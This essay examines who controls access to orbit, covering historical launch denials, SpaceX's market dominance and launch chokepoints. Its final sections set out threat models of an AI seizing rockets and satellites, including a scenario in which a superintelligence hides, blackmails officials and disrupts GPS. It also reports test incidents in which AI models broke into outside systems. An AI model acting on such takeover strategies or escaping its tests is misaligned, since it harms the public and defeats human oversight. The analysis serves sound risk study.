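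China never lost its access to orbit. It kept launching its own satellites, including the first of its BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000, and later sold foreign customers Chinese satellites and launches together. The United States had no say in those sales. It had closed a market to China's rockets and given China another reason to make everything itself.

### Soyuz as a lifeline and a lever

The United States has also depended on another country to send its astronauts into orbit. It retired the Space Shuttle in July 2011, and every American who went into orbit after that rode on a Russian Soyuz until SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts on 30 May 2020. China was the only other country that could launch people, but a 2011 US law largely prevented NASA from working with it.

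Russia never refused NASA a seat while NASA relied on it to launch astronauts. After the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans could send their astronauts up by trampoline. The flights continued, partly because Russia needed the money and shared the space station with the United States. NASA paid about $90 million for its last seat of the period, several times the price before the Shuttle retired. Although Russia never carried out a threat, the dependence also had political consequences, because Congress had to keep extending an exemption from its own non-proliferation law so that NASA could go on paying Russia.

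Rogozin was running the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A Soyuz rocket was about to launch 36 internet satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government. Roscosmos said it would go ahead only if Britain sold its stake and OneWeb guaranteed that no military would use the satellites. Britain refused. On 3 March OneWeb suspended its launches from the Russian-run spaceport at Baikonur, and Russia kept the 36 satellites.

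OneWeb resumed launches in less than eight months. India's LVM3 rocket carried its next 36 satellites in October 2022, and SpaceX, whose Starlink network competes with OneWeb's, launched more in December. By the end of March 2023, OneWeb had enough satellites to cover the globe. The LVM3's upper stage uses a large cryogenic engine that India developed itself and was still testing when the minister answered parliament in 2014. Russia had agreed to withhold cryogenic engine technology from India thirty years before it lost OneWeb as a customer to the LVM3.

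### Why denial has bought time and little else

After a refusal, buying from another supplier has taken months, or a few years at most, while building a replacement has taken about a decade or two.

| Dependent party | What the supplier controlled | Access in the meantime | Independent means |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and West Germany | American launches for commercial satellites | Experimental satellites only, from 1974 | Ariane, 11 years after NASA's answer |
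| India | Russian engine technology, under American pressure | Foreign launches and finished Russian engines | Own engine, after 20 years |
| China's launch industry | Satellites with American parts | Own satellites, but almost no foreign customers for about six years | Already had its own rockets |
| United States | Russian seats for astronauts | Soyuz seats at a rising price | Crew Dragon, after nearly 9 years |
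| OneWeb | Russian launches | None for under 8 months | Never built its own rocket |

The figures in the last column overstate the effect of denial. Europe was already trying to build a rocket, India's engineers would have needed years in any case, and the United States had chosen to retire the Shuttle before its replacement was ready. A better estimate would compare the date each party succeeded with the date it would have succeeded without the refusal, but nobody knows the second date.

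The sample also overrepresents failed attempts at denial, because parties that gave up are easy to overlook. In the early 1990s, largely under American pressure, South Africa abandoned a satellite launcher it had derived from a missile, and it has never reached orbit with its own rocket. Denial can therefore end a programme permanently if the country is small enough or has enough to gain from giving in. The countries that got round denial were rich, large or both.

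Every customer that got around a supplier's refusal relied on something that a superintelligence might remove. OneWeb could buy from two other sellers, one of them a direct competitor. Europe and India had their own factories, engineers and launch sites, and decades in which nobody attacked them. The suppliers also bargained, because they wanted something from the customers they were refusing or from others who were watching. An AI that controlled every major supplier would leave customers no other seller, and it might have no use for their money.

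Advanced AI could also help the excluded party. India spent much of its delay finding out why pumps failed and tanks cracked, and good AI engineers might have solved such problems far sooner. Future denial might therefore be shorter than in the past if the excluded party kept its own AI systems and factories, though even a short delay might be enough for a breakaway to succeed. If the excluded party lost those systems and factories, denial might last much longer than before.

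### Plans to hold orbit by force

Almost as soon as satellites existed, soldiers and politicians imagined control of space far more complete than refusing a sale. In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Lyndon Johnson, then the leader of the Senate's Democrats, told colleagues that control of space meant control of the world. The following year the US Army drew up plans for a garrison on the Moon. President Eisenhower was more interested in spy satellites, which would have to cross Soviet territory, so he had good reason to want a world in which anyone's satellite could pass over any country. Sputnik had helped him by setting a precedent when it flew over other countries.

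Both superpowers later built weapons that could destroy satellites, but neither fired one at the other's. Goswami's *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* describes a lasting division between a "sanctuary" school, which wants to keep weapons out of orbit to preserve stability, and a school that thinks space will inevitably become a battlefield like land and sea. The Hoover Institution's *Space Power* names Ronald Reagan's 1980s missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, as the only public proposal by a major power to put conventional weapons in space, although the current American project, Golden Dome, has revived the idea. Reagan's stated purpose was to stop nuclear missiles rather than to decide who could launch satellites.

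In *Astropolitik* (2002), the political scientist Everett Dolman proposed using such weapons to control access to space. He took the idea of chokepoints at sea from the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan and applied it to low Earth orbit. As McKenna (2021) describes the plan in *In Search of Global Security*, the United States would withdraw from the treaties that limit what it may do in space, place lasers and other weapons in orbit before anyone else could, and then let other countries through for trade but not to set up weapons of their own.

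Dolman thought this was practical at the time, and The Space Review's review of his book quotes his proposal to seize low orbit with "current and near term capacities". Nearly a quarter of a century later, no country has attempted it. The US Space Force, founded in 2019, does aim for what it calls space superiority. But Goswami reports that its 2025 planning framework uses the term to mean that American forces can operate when and where they choose without serious interference. That doesn't require controlling everyone else's access to space, just as a navy can operate freely at sea without inspecting every ship.

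Dolman's case depends heavily on the gatekeeper being the United States, whose constitutional checks and balances supposedly make it the country least likely to abuse such power. Havercroft and Duvall disagree in *Critical Astropolitics*. As McKenna summarises their objections, most of humanity would have no vote in the government that controlled its access to space. Dolman also assumes that rivalry makes lasting cooperation between states impossible, yet promises that American dominance would produce cooperation for everyone's benefit. McKenna is more sympathetic to Dolman and thinks American dominance might spread democratic institutions and prevent wars, but fears that trying to achieve it could bring nuclear powers to the brink of war.

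In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political theorist Daniel Deudney calls the ring of armed satellites that the plan would need "starkly utopian", because rivals would disrupt it or put up their own. If the plan did succeed, he expects it to lead towards a world hierarchy with totalitarian tendencies and means of surveillance that no earlier tyranny possessed. He would rather strengthen arms control and the existing space treaty. McKenna finds this too hopeful, because the asteroid-deflection system that Deudney wants countries to develop together could itself become a terrible weapon.

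Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space strategy, compares Earth orbit to a coastline rather than the open sea, because forces on the shore can strike ships offshore. Satellites in low orbit pass within range of missiles, lasers and jammers on the ground, and they depend on ground stations that an enemy can attack. On this view, a country may gain an advantage in orbit for a time or for a particular purpose, but its control will remain partial and contested. Command of space also would not give a country command of the Earth, because wars are still decided by what happens on the ground.

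Bowen's objection seems the stronger one against a state that tries to seize orbit while its rivals are still armed. Dolman's plan requires the first few satellites to survive until the rest join them, and several countries could prevent that. The number of armed satellites a blockade would take, and whether they could intercept a rocket in time, depend on physics as well as strategy.

Both critics assume somebody on the ground can fight back. An AI that had already disarmed every government would face no missiles from the ground and no rival satellite constellation, so it could build its blockade slowly. Dolman's reassurance would also fail, because it depends on courts, elections and a legislature that can restrain whoever controls access to space.

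## Who controls the means of reaching orbit today?

SpaceX, the American company founded by Elon Musk, carries about four-fifths of the mass launched to orbit worldwide. Many of its customers would struggle to replace it quickly. But China, Russia and several smaller powers fly their own rockets, which SpaceX cannot ground.

### Half the launches and most of the mass

There were 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025, more than in any earlier year. According to Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which uses data from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, SpaceX made 170 of these attempts, or 52%, and all other American launchers together made 11. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* counts 93 launches by China and 17 by Russia. Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends* lists eight for Europe, five for India, four for Japan, and one each for Iran, Israel, South Korea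 and Australia. Most of the rest were small rockets that Rocket Lab, an American company, flew from New Zealand.

The pace has slowed a little since. McDowell's running count, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, stood at 226 launch attempts in late September 2026, 121 of them American, a rate of about 300 a year.

The American lead is much larger by mass. Aviation Week reports McDowell's totals for 2025 as 2,921 tons for the United States, 338 for China and 67 for Russia. That is about 16 tons for each American launch and less than 4 for each Chinese one. BryceTech estimates that the whole world launched 2,700 tonnes of spacecraft, less than McDowell's American figure alone, so the totals depend on what one counts. The shares are more consistent. According to SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly* (2026), the company has launched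 more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023.

### Is SpaceX a new East India Company?

Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) reach nearly the same number in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a University of Cambridge working paper. They put SpaceX's share of the mass launched to orbit worldwide at close to 80% in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2014, and its share of the American total at 94%. For the American figure, they identified each rocket's manufacturer and weighted it by the mass the rocket sent to orbit that year. Their data come from an unpublished manuscript by Terzi and a colleague, so the details are hard to check. But the Washington Examiner gives SpaceX's total for 2025 as just over 2,200 tons, about 81% of BryceTech's estimate for the world.

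The university's publicity was less careful about what the percentages measure. A summary by the Bennett School of Public Policy, where Terzi works, gives 94% as SpaceX's share of American launches. This is correct by coincidence, since SpaceX's 170 of 181 American launches also come to 94%. Another of the school's pages, *Research compares SpaceX's dominance of orbit* (2026), puts SpaceX's share of the world's launches at 75%, which is far too high.

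Marcuzzi and Terzi attribute SpaceX's dominance to the economics of reusable rockets. Recovering a rocket pays off only if it flies often, and for decades there was too little cargo for that. SpaceX created its own cargo, the Starlink internet satellites, which took up 72% of its launches in 2025. Frequent flights then reduced its costs and gave it experience that competitors couldn't match.

The 80% includes SpaceX's own Starlink satellites. Excluding them, SpaceX may have carried only about half of the mass launched in 2025, and possibly less. If every SpaceX launch had carried the same load, the company would have flown about 600 tonnes for customers, while all other launchers carried about 500. Starlink flights tend to be nearly full, so the customer total was probably lower.

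Marcuzzi and Terzi compare SpaceX with the chartered companies that European states used to trade and rule in Asia, especially the English East India Company, founded in 1600. Those companies also worked beyond the effective reach of any government's law and mixed public and private purposes. Governments hesitated to restrain them for fear of helping a foreign rival, and Marcuzzi and Terzi think the US government has the same reason to be lenient with SpaceX while competing with China. Parliament did not end the English company's monopoly on trade with India until 1813, and the British government took over its territories only in 1858.

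In June 2025, SpaceX's Dragon capsule was NASA's only American way to send astronauts to the space station. That month, after President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule, though he soon backed down.

The comparison with the East India Company works less well for coercion. The company had a legal right to keep other British merchants out of its trade, and by the early nineteenth century it commanded about 200,000 soldiers. SpaceX has no such right and no army, and NASA has deliberately paid for competitors. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but argue that a company can accumulate power there in much the same way. Even so, the East India Company's history is a poor precedent for closing a frontier. Dutch, French and Portuguese ships kept sailing to Asia for most of its existence, because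 their governments had companies of their own.

Their measure of market share also overstates the old companies' dominance. It compares SpaceX's share of all payload mass with each company's share of only the tonnage that sailed from Europe round the Cape of Good Hope, which excludes Asian merchants' ships.

### The next generation of rockets

SpaceX's lead could soon grow, because its much larger rocket, Starship, has begun to deliver satellites. Its mission of 28 September 2026 placed 26 Starlink satellites in orbit even though one engine on each stage shut down early (Boyle, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, 2026). The next flight, on 13 November, carried another 26. About 22 and a half hours after liftoff, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the upper stage for the first time (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught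 by launch tower*, 2026). The booster missed its planned catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, so SpaceX has still not recovered both stages from a single flight.

Each batch of 26 satellites adds about as much capacity to the Starlink network as ten launches of Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, according to SpaceX figures given in *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026).

Starship's closest American competitor is New Glenn, built by Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin. A New Glenn exploded during an engine test on 28 May 2026 and damaged the rocket's only launch pad (Tech Times, *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026*, 2026). Blue Origin had rebuilt the launch tower by late October and, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026), hoped to fly again in November.

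China recovered its first orbital boosters this summer, more than ten years after SpaceX first did so in December 2015. The state-owned Long March 10B came back from its maiden flight, and the private company LandSpace recovered a booster a few weeks later, in August, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026). The gap fits the estimate, repeated by Marcuzzi and Terzi, that SpaceX is about ten years ahead, but a follower can often progress faster than the leader did because it already knows the technology works.

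Europe is further behind. Seven of its eight launches in 2025 used Ariane 6 or Vega C, neither of which is reusable, and the eighth, by the German startup Isar Aerospace, failed.

### Could one country have 99% of launch capacity?

In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity "once Starship is flying". The published summary includes no flight rate or payload for this projection. In Geekspin's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will carry 99% of Earth's cargo to space*, Musk similarly expects SpaceX to carry about 99% of all payload mass when Starship flies "several times a day", even if everyone else triples their launches.

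Countries other than the United States launched roughly 400 tonnes in 2025, most of it Chinese. To account for 99% of the total, the United States would have to launch 99 times that much. The table uses an assumed payload of 100 tonnes per Starship, which is about what SpaceX is aiming for.

| Mass launched by all other countries | American mass needed for a 99% share | Starship flights needed |
|---|---|---|
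| 400 tonnes a year, as in 2025 | 39,600 tonnes | 396 a year, or about 1 a day |
| 1,200 tonnes, three times as much | 118,800 tonnes | 1,188 a year, or about 3 a day |
| 4,000 tonnes, ten times as much | 396,000 tonnes | 3,960 a year, or about 11 a day |

Musk's arithmetic is therefore sound, but Starship flies far less often than these rates require. Its first two orbital flights were 46 days apart, a pace of about eight a year, and even the first row of the table requires about fifty times that. Falcon 9 took fifteen years from its first flight to reach 165 launches in a year. However, CSIS reports that a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 set a target of enabling more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and 400 Starship round trips would account for 800 of them.

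Somebody would also have to pay for the flights. The first row implies about 15 times as much cargo as the world launched in 2025. Data centres in orbit might provide some of that cargo, but Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* says they depend on Starship cutting launch costs to about $100 per kilogram or less. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the 2025 average at just under $4,000 per kilogram.

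A forecast from the research organisation RAND is compatible with Parrack's because it counts launches rather than mass. In *Blind Spot Indicators for Space*, Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) used regression analysis to estimate about a 20% chance that China will pass the United States in annual launches by 2030. They also found that the American lead is larger in satellites per launch. If China launched 400 rockets in a year with 10 tonnes on each, and the United States launched 300 Starships with 100 tonnes on each, China would lead in launches but the United States would have launched 88% of the two countries' combined payload mass.

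That example also shows that the 99% share is fragile. To keep it, the US would have to launch 99 more tonnes for every tonne another country adds, and China's launches could grow because it has only just begun to recover its boosters. A share above 90% is much less fragile. If Starship flew 400 times a year and the rest of the world launched ten times as much as it does now, the American share would still be about 91%.

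### Engines, pads, propellant and permission

A rocket launch requires engines, a pad, propellant, some knowledge of what is already in orbit, and usually a licence. Each is a possible chokepoint, but some could be used to stop a launch much more easily than others.

Engine supply is a serious weakness for launch companies that buy their engines, but a minor one for those that make their own. SpaceX builds the engines for Falcon 9 and Starship. Blue Origin's BE-4 engine powers both its own New Glenn rocket and Vulcan, the rocket of the older American company United Launch Alliance. A fault in the BE-4 could therefore ground the two main American alternatives to SpaceX at the same time.

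Launch sites are harder to replace. The explosion in May grounded New Glenn for at least five months, and Blue Origin has since decided to build a second pad, as Space.com reported in *Blue Origin adding second pad to Cape Canaveral launch complex*. Europe's Ariane 6 also has only one pad, in French Guiana. Even SpaceX launched all its 2025 Falcon 9 missions from Florida and California.

The United States may soon run short of room at its launch sites. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry group, modelled future demand by assigning satellites to rockets and to the sites that may launch them. In one scenario, the largest rockets flew at essentially full capacity. According to Ex Terra's summary of the report, *U.S. Launch Capacity Could Fall Short as Satellite Demand Surges* (2026), the group concludes that existing spaceports and regulators are already under strain. Its members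 would benefit from the federal money it wants for launch sites, but the New Glenn accident suggests the worry is reasonable.

Propellant is probably the weakest chokepoint, because liquid oxygen comes from the air and most rockets burn common fuels. A Starship uses a little over 1,000 tonnes of methane, so 400 flights a year would use less than a thousandth of American natural gas production. Local shortages can still delay launches. In 2021, pandemic demand for medical oxygen disrupted liquid nitrogen deliveries to a launch site in California and delayed a NASA satellite, but only by about a week. Solid rocket boosters are more exposed, since they need ammonium perchlorate, an oxidiser for which the United States has long depended on a single domestic producer.

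A government can quickly stop its own companies from launching by withholding licences. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve American commercial launches, and Starship's November flight still lacked approval three days before its planned date. After a Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, the world's most heavily used rocket was grounded for about two weeks while SpaceX and the FAA dealt with the cause. Chinese and Russian rockets could still fly during that time because they need no American licence.

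Withholding tracking data is the least effective of these ways to stop a launch. The US military publishes the catalogue of orbiting objects that many operators rely on to avoid collisions. The catalogue held 32,214 objects at the end of 2025, according to McDowell's analysis, as reported by Aviation Week. An operator who lost access could still launch, but would run a greater risk of collision and might have trouble getting insurance. Russia and China also have their own tracking radars.

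### Why a large share is not a blockade

SpaceX has a large share of the launch market, but it has very little power to keep other space powers out of orbit, because they could still get there without it.

Countries without rockets are in a weaker position. Davidson estimates in *Chokepoints in Space Power* that about 80 countries have operated satellites, but fewer than 15 can launch them independently, and only a few of those have the industry to maintain large systems in orbit. If SpaceX turned away all its customers, the other launchers might have to roughly double what they carry, which they could not do in a year. OneWeb found other rockets within months of losing its Russian ones, but SpaceX supplied some of them.

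The United States government is one of those customers. CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that market concentration weakens the government's bargaining power and that a disruption at one supplier could harm the armed forces. A congressional commission also warns, in USCC's *The Final Frontier* (2025), that if China took the lead in space, other countries could come to rely on its systems and standards for a long time.

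A dominant launch company could also squeeze out rivals without refusing to serve anyone. Low prices take away the customers that a new rocket needs, although China and Europe are willing to pay more to have their own rockets. Crowding in orbit may be harder to overcome by spending more. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that SpaceX already has close to 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans 42,000, which use up orbital positions and radio frequencies that latecomers will need. This makes it harder to run a large satellite network in low orbit, but it doesn't stop rockets from traveling to the Moon.

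A dominant launcher would need force to stop a country that has its own rockets, and that country could use force too. About thirty countries have ballistic missiles, including many that have never put anything in orbit, and launch pads are large, fixed targets. Parrack and Davidson treat launch dominance and locking rivals out as separate questions. They discuss how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites, and whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but refrain from using it.

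A very large share of launch capacity does provide speed. The United States now launches about seven times as much mass as all other countries combined, so it matches their yearly total in about seven weeks. With 99% of the world total, it would do so in less than four days. A government, a company or an AI that had gained control of the company's systems could use that capacity to put a large force or an industrial base in orbit before rivals had launched more than a handful of rockets in reply.

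## How could an AI gain control of rockets and satellites, and what power would that give it?

People could give an AI control of rockets and satellites to save themselves work, a company could let its own AI run them, or an AI could break into the systems that control them. Break-ins attract the most attention but are probably the easiest to reverse. Even an AI that took control of thousands of satellites would struggle to rule anyone with them unless it also had forces on the ground.

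### Decisions that people already leave to machines

Satellite operators rely on software for many decisions because there are too many for people to make. SpaceX's Starlink satellites use tracking data from the US military to predict when another object will pass too close, and move aside without human approval. SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, that its satellites made about 144,000 of these manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or roughly one every two minutes.

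For decades, if a rocket veered towards a town, an officer on the ground sent a command to destroy it. Since 2017, Falcon 9 has carried a computer that can do this automatically. It compares the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch, and destroys the rocket if it crosses them. The computer follows fixed rules, does not learn, and works separately from the computer that steers the rocket. An AI could gain power over it only through the people or software that write, test and load the rules.

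Some spacecraft also use machine learning. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg let an AI control which way a small satellite pointed. NASA's Curiosity rover chooses some of the rocks it examines on Mars, where a radio signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive. In *Safely advancing a spacefaring humanity with artificial intelligence*, Richards, Cernev and colleagues (2023) expect a mature economy beyond Earth to depend much more on autonomous vehicles and robots than on astronauts.

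They also describe how delegation could go wrong without any AI wanting power. Suppose a company trains a maintenance system to keep costs down and allow as many launches as possible. The system might learn to ignore wear on the equipment, which could kill passengers. Engineers have few chances to find such faults in advance because they can't easily test a system in the conditions it will face in space.

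Project Maven, run by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses AI to find targets by combining satellite images with other data. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used it to strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day, with about a tenth of the analysts they would once have needed. An official at the agency has since said it can handle 5,000 a day. Having a person review each of those targets for ten minutes would take about 100 people working eight-hour shifts, so commanders will be tempted to allow less time.

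Bajraktari (2025) argues in *AI+ Space* that activity in orbit is becoming too fast and extensive for human operators. Bajraktari heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that wants the United States to dominate AI. Bajraktari wants AI to support both collision avoidance and "counter-space operations" (action against an enemy's satellites). The argument is convincing for collision avoidance, where a late decision can destroy a satellite, but weaker for attacks, because a mistaken attack could start a war before anyone noticed the mistake.

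In principle, people can take back any decision they have delegated. SpaceX could switch off Starlink's automatic collision avoidance, but it would then have to hire an enormous staff or accept more collisions. Operators might therefore keep using a system they had begun to distrust, which is one way people could gradually lose access to space without open conflict.

### When a rocket company builds AI

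In February 2026, SpaceX merged with xAI, an AI developer also founded by Elon Musk. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. If a company like this let its own AI run its rockets and satellites, the AI would control them with its owner's permission and wouldn't need to get past any defences.

Other AI developers depend on SpaceX. Google rents 110,000 Nvidia chips from it for $920 million a month and wants more, according to Musk in Popa (2026), *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft over the summer. If SpaceX cut off these customers, they would lose computing power, and some would also lose launches to orbit.

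SpaceX now wants to put the computers in orbit as well. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved its request to launch up to a million satellites that would work together as a data centre, CBS News reported in *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* (2026). According to an FCC notice (2026), SpaceX described the system in its application as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. The satellites, called Starmind, would run on sunlight at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and use lasers to communicate with one another and with Starlink.

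Each satellite would supply its computers with about 120 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *FCC gives SpaceX the go-ahead to build a million-satellite data center network* (2026). A million of them would supply 120 gigawatts, about two and a half times the average power that all the world's data centres used in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's estimate. That is still only about one part in three thousand trillion of the Sun's output.

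The timetable is very ambitious. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy a tenth of the million satellites by 2035 and half by November 2038. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 in three years would mean adding 365 satellites a day, or about as many each month as the roughly 11,000 SpaceX has in orbit now. Even if each weighed a tonne, the annual total would be about 50 times the mass the world launched in 2025. TechSpot adds a deadline of 2040 for the full million, but Newsweek notes that the approval doesn't specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all.

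A network of a million satellites would also require much more delegation. If each satellite had to dodge as often as a Starlink satellite did in early 2025, the network would make more than one manoeuvre every second.

SpaceX has competitors, though they are at an earlier stage. Blue Origin asked in March for permission to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites under the name Project Sunrise, according to a filing listed by the FCC (2026). GeekWire reports that SpaceX objected by submitting Amazon's petition against SpaceX's own data centre and asking the regulator to apply the same arguments to Blue Origin's. China plans to launch AI data centres within five years and to have an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030, according to state media reports cited by Newsweek.

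Google has hardware in orbit, but it relied on SpaceX to launch it. A Falcon 9 launched Google's prototype satellite, with four of the company's AI chips aboard, on 1 October 2026 (Rojas, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, 2026). Later that month, the satellite returned the first AI response from one of Google's data-centre chips in space (Beals, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, 2026). In November, Google ordered a launch on Blue Origin's New Glenn (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

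An AI running in orbit would be harder to shut down by force, because police cannot enter a satellite and a power company cannot cut its supply. Its owner could still turn it off, at least while the owner's staff controlled the commands. The AI also could not run for long without factories and launch pads on Earth, because its satellites would need constant replacement. If they lasted five years, as Starlink satellites are designed to do, a network of a million would need about 550 new ones every day, all with chips and solar panels made on Earth.

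A more immediate concern is how much power a satellite network's owner has. In 2022 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, limited what Ukraine's forces could do in the war by refusing a Ukrainian request for Starlink coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. An AI that managed the network could do the same if its owner told it to, or if nobody was checking what it did.

Ownership gives an AI or its backers more lasting control than a break-in does. This is because ownership is legal, and the company's customers, employees and shareholders have reasons to keep the business running. SpaceX filed in July for another 100,000 communications satellites (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). A government that saw a danger could still withdraw a licence or take over the company, but it might hesitate if its own army relied on the service.

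### Breaking in through the ground

An intruder would usually reach a satellite through its ground segment, the stations, networks and control rooms on Earth that command it and receive its data. The best-known case is the attack on Viasat, an American satellite internet company, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access system at a ground centre in Turin and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. Ukraine's forces lost some of their communications. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia.

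The attackers cut customers off from the satellite by disabling their modems, without having to damage or take over the satellite itself. Viasat moved some customers to backup systems within days, but it also had to send out tens of thousands of replacement modems.

In 2008, somebody interfered with Terra, a NASA satellite that observes the Earth, for about two minutes in June and nine in October. A US congressional commission reported in 2011 that the intruder had completed every step needed to command the satellite but sent no commands. Few such cases are on the public record, and operators have an incentive not to publicise them.

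Satellite security improves slowly, partly because technicians can't inspect a satellite or replace its hardware once it is in orbit. Many satellites stay in service for 15 years or more, so some run on designs that predate today's threats. Several operators may also buy parts from the same supplier, whose mistakes then affect all of them. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Maryland found that about half of the geostationary satellite links they examined carried unencrypted internet traffic. This serious weakness let outsiders read private data, but it didn't give them control of the satellites.

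AI systems have already broken into real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

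Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These cases are strong evidence that an AI can get into ordinary company networks without a person directing each step. Satellite operators and launch companies use such networks too, and the malicious package shows that an attack can also come through a supplier. But none of these models is known to have commanded a spacecraft. Getting from an office network to a satellite's controls may require secret keys, specialist knowledge of that satellite and enough time undetected. The models had also been following instructions to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether an AI would choose to seize satellites for itself.

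An AI that broke into a launch company's systems would find it very hard to launch a rocket without permission, because people have to move the rocket to the pad and fuel it, and they would probably notice. It could ground rockets more easily, because no company will launch one if it can't trust the software. But the company could check its systems and restore clean copies, perhaps within weeks. To keep rockets grounded for years, an AI would have to break into every launch company and government launch programme repeatedly, while all of them were looking for it.

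### What could an AI do with satellites alone?

A thought experiment published in August 2026 is about how much power an AI could gain from satellites and little else. In it, a superintelligence acting for itself or for a small group has some control over several hundred to several thousand commercial satellites belonging to 10 to 15 operators. About 15,800 satellites were working at the time, roughly two-thirds of them Starlink's. The AI has no robots, factories, land or human agents, and cannot get into well-protected military satellites. It can do simple things online, such as trading shares or sending messages, and is extremely good at persuasion and hacking.

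The analysis distinguishes three levels of power. Disruption is temporary chaos or loss of services. Coercion is pressure that lasts long enough to make people do particular things. Control is a durable ability to set policy and enforce it. The AI can disrupt easily and coerce to some extent, but it can control only limited areas for a short time.

An AI could cause the most disruption through navigation satellites. Systems such as GPS provide precise time as well as position, and many mobile phone networks use that time to keep base stations synchronised to within one to three millionths of a second. Stock exchanges use it to record the order of trades. Interference with GPS already affects more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly as a side effect of wars. An AI that could cause such interference deliberately might ground flights in one region and offer to stop if the government met its demands.

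The AI could use communications satellites to cut people off or mislead them. Hackers have already replaced Ukrainian television programmes with footage of a military parade in Moscow. Sub-Saharan Africa and the Pacific islands would be especially vulnerable, because many homes there get television directly from satellites and some places have few undersea cables. North America, Europe and East Asia have many other ways to communicate. False messages would also be less persuasive once people knew somebody had taken over the satellites.

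Imaging satellites could help the AI most while it remained hidden. According to the analysis, 500 of them, each photographing a strip 20 km wide from 500 km up, would pass over a given spot on the equator about every 6.3 hours. That is right on average, because each satellite would cross the equator in daylight about 15 times a day, once per orbit. Together, the 500 would photograph about 150,000 km of equator a day, nearly four times its length. Clouds would hide more than half of the ground on each pass, though radar satellites can image the ground through them.

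The best commercial images show details about 30 cm across. They can reveal a yacht that an official shouldn't be able to afford, or troops that a government has denied deploying, but not a face or a document. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already receives more data than its analysts can examine, and a superintelligence could examine all of it. It might count ships and lorries to predict company profits, trade on those predictions, and use the most embarrassing discoveries for blackmail.

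In the analysis's most ambitious scenario, the AI first quietly collects money and secrets, then leaks information to sway elections or start a conflict, and finally causes open disruption on several fronts. This disruption exposes the AI. Investigators can identify which satellites are behaving abnormally and trace the commands to particular ground stations, which operators can shut down or fix. Governments could destroy the remaining satellites if necessary.

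The AI also loses if the conflict is long. It cannot replace a satellite, while its opponents can recover week by week by repairing equipment, switching to cables and bringing backup clocks into use. The author concludes that the AI would do better to stay hidden, and that even then it would probably be discovered eventually.

### Where the reassuring figures come from

The analysis supports its conclusion by comparing the cost of losing GPS, about $1 billion a day for the United States, with the $9.6 billion a day that COVID-19 cost. The GPS figure comes from a 2019 study by RTI International, a research institute, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RTI estimated that a 30-day outage would cost between $16 billion and $45 billion depending on the season, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion a day. The study covered ten industries, not including commercial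 aviation, and did not estimate the cost of an outage lasting months.

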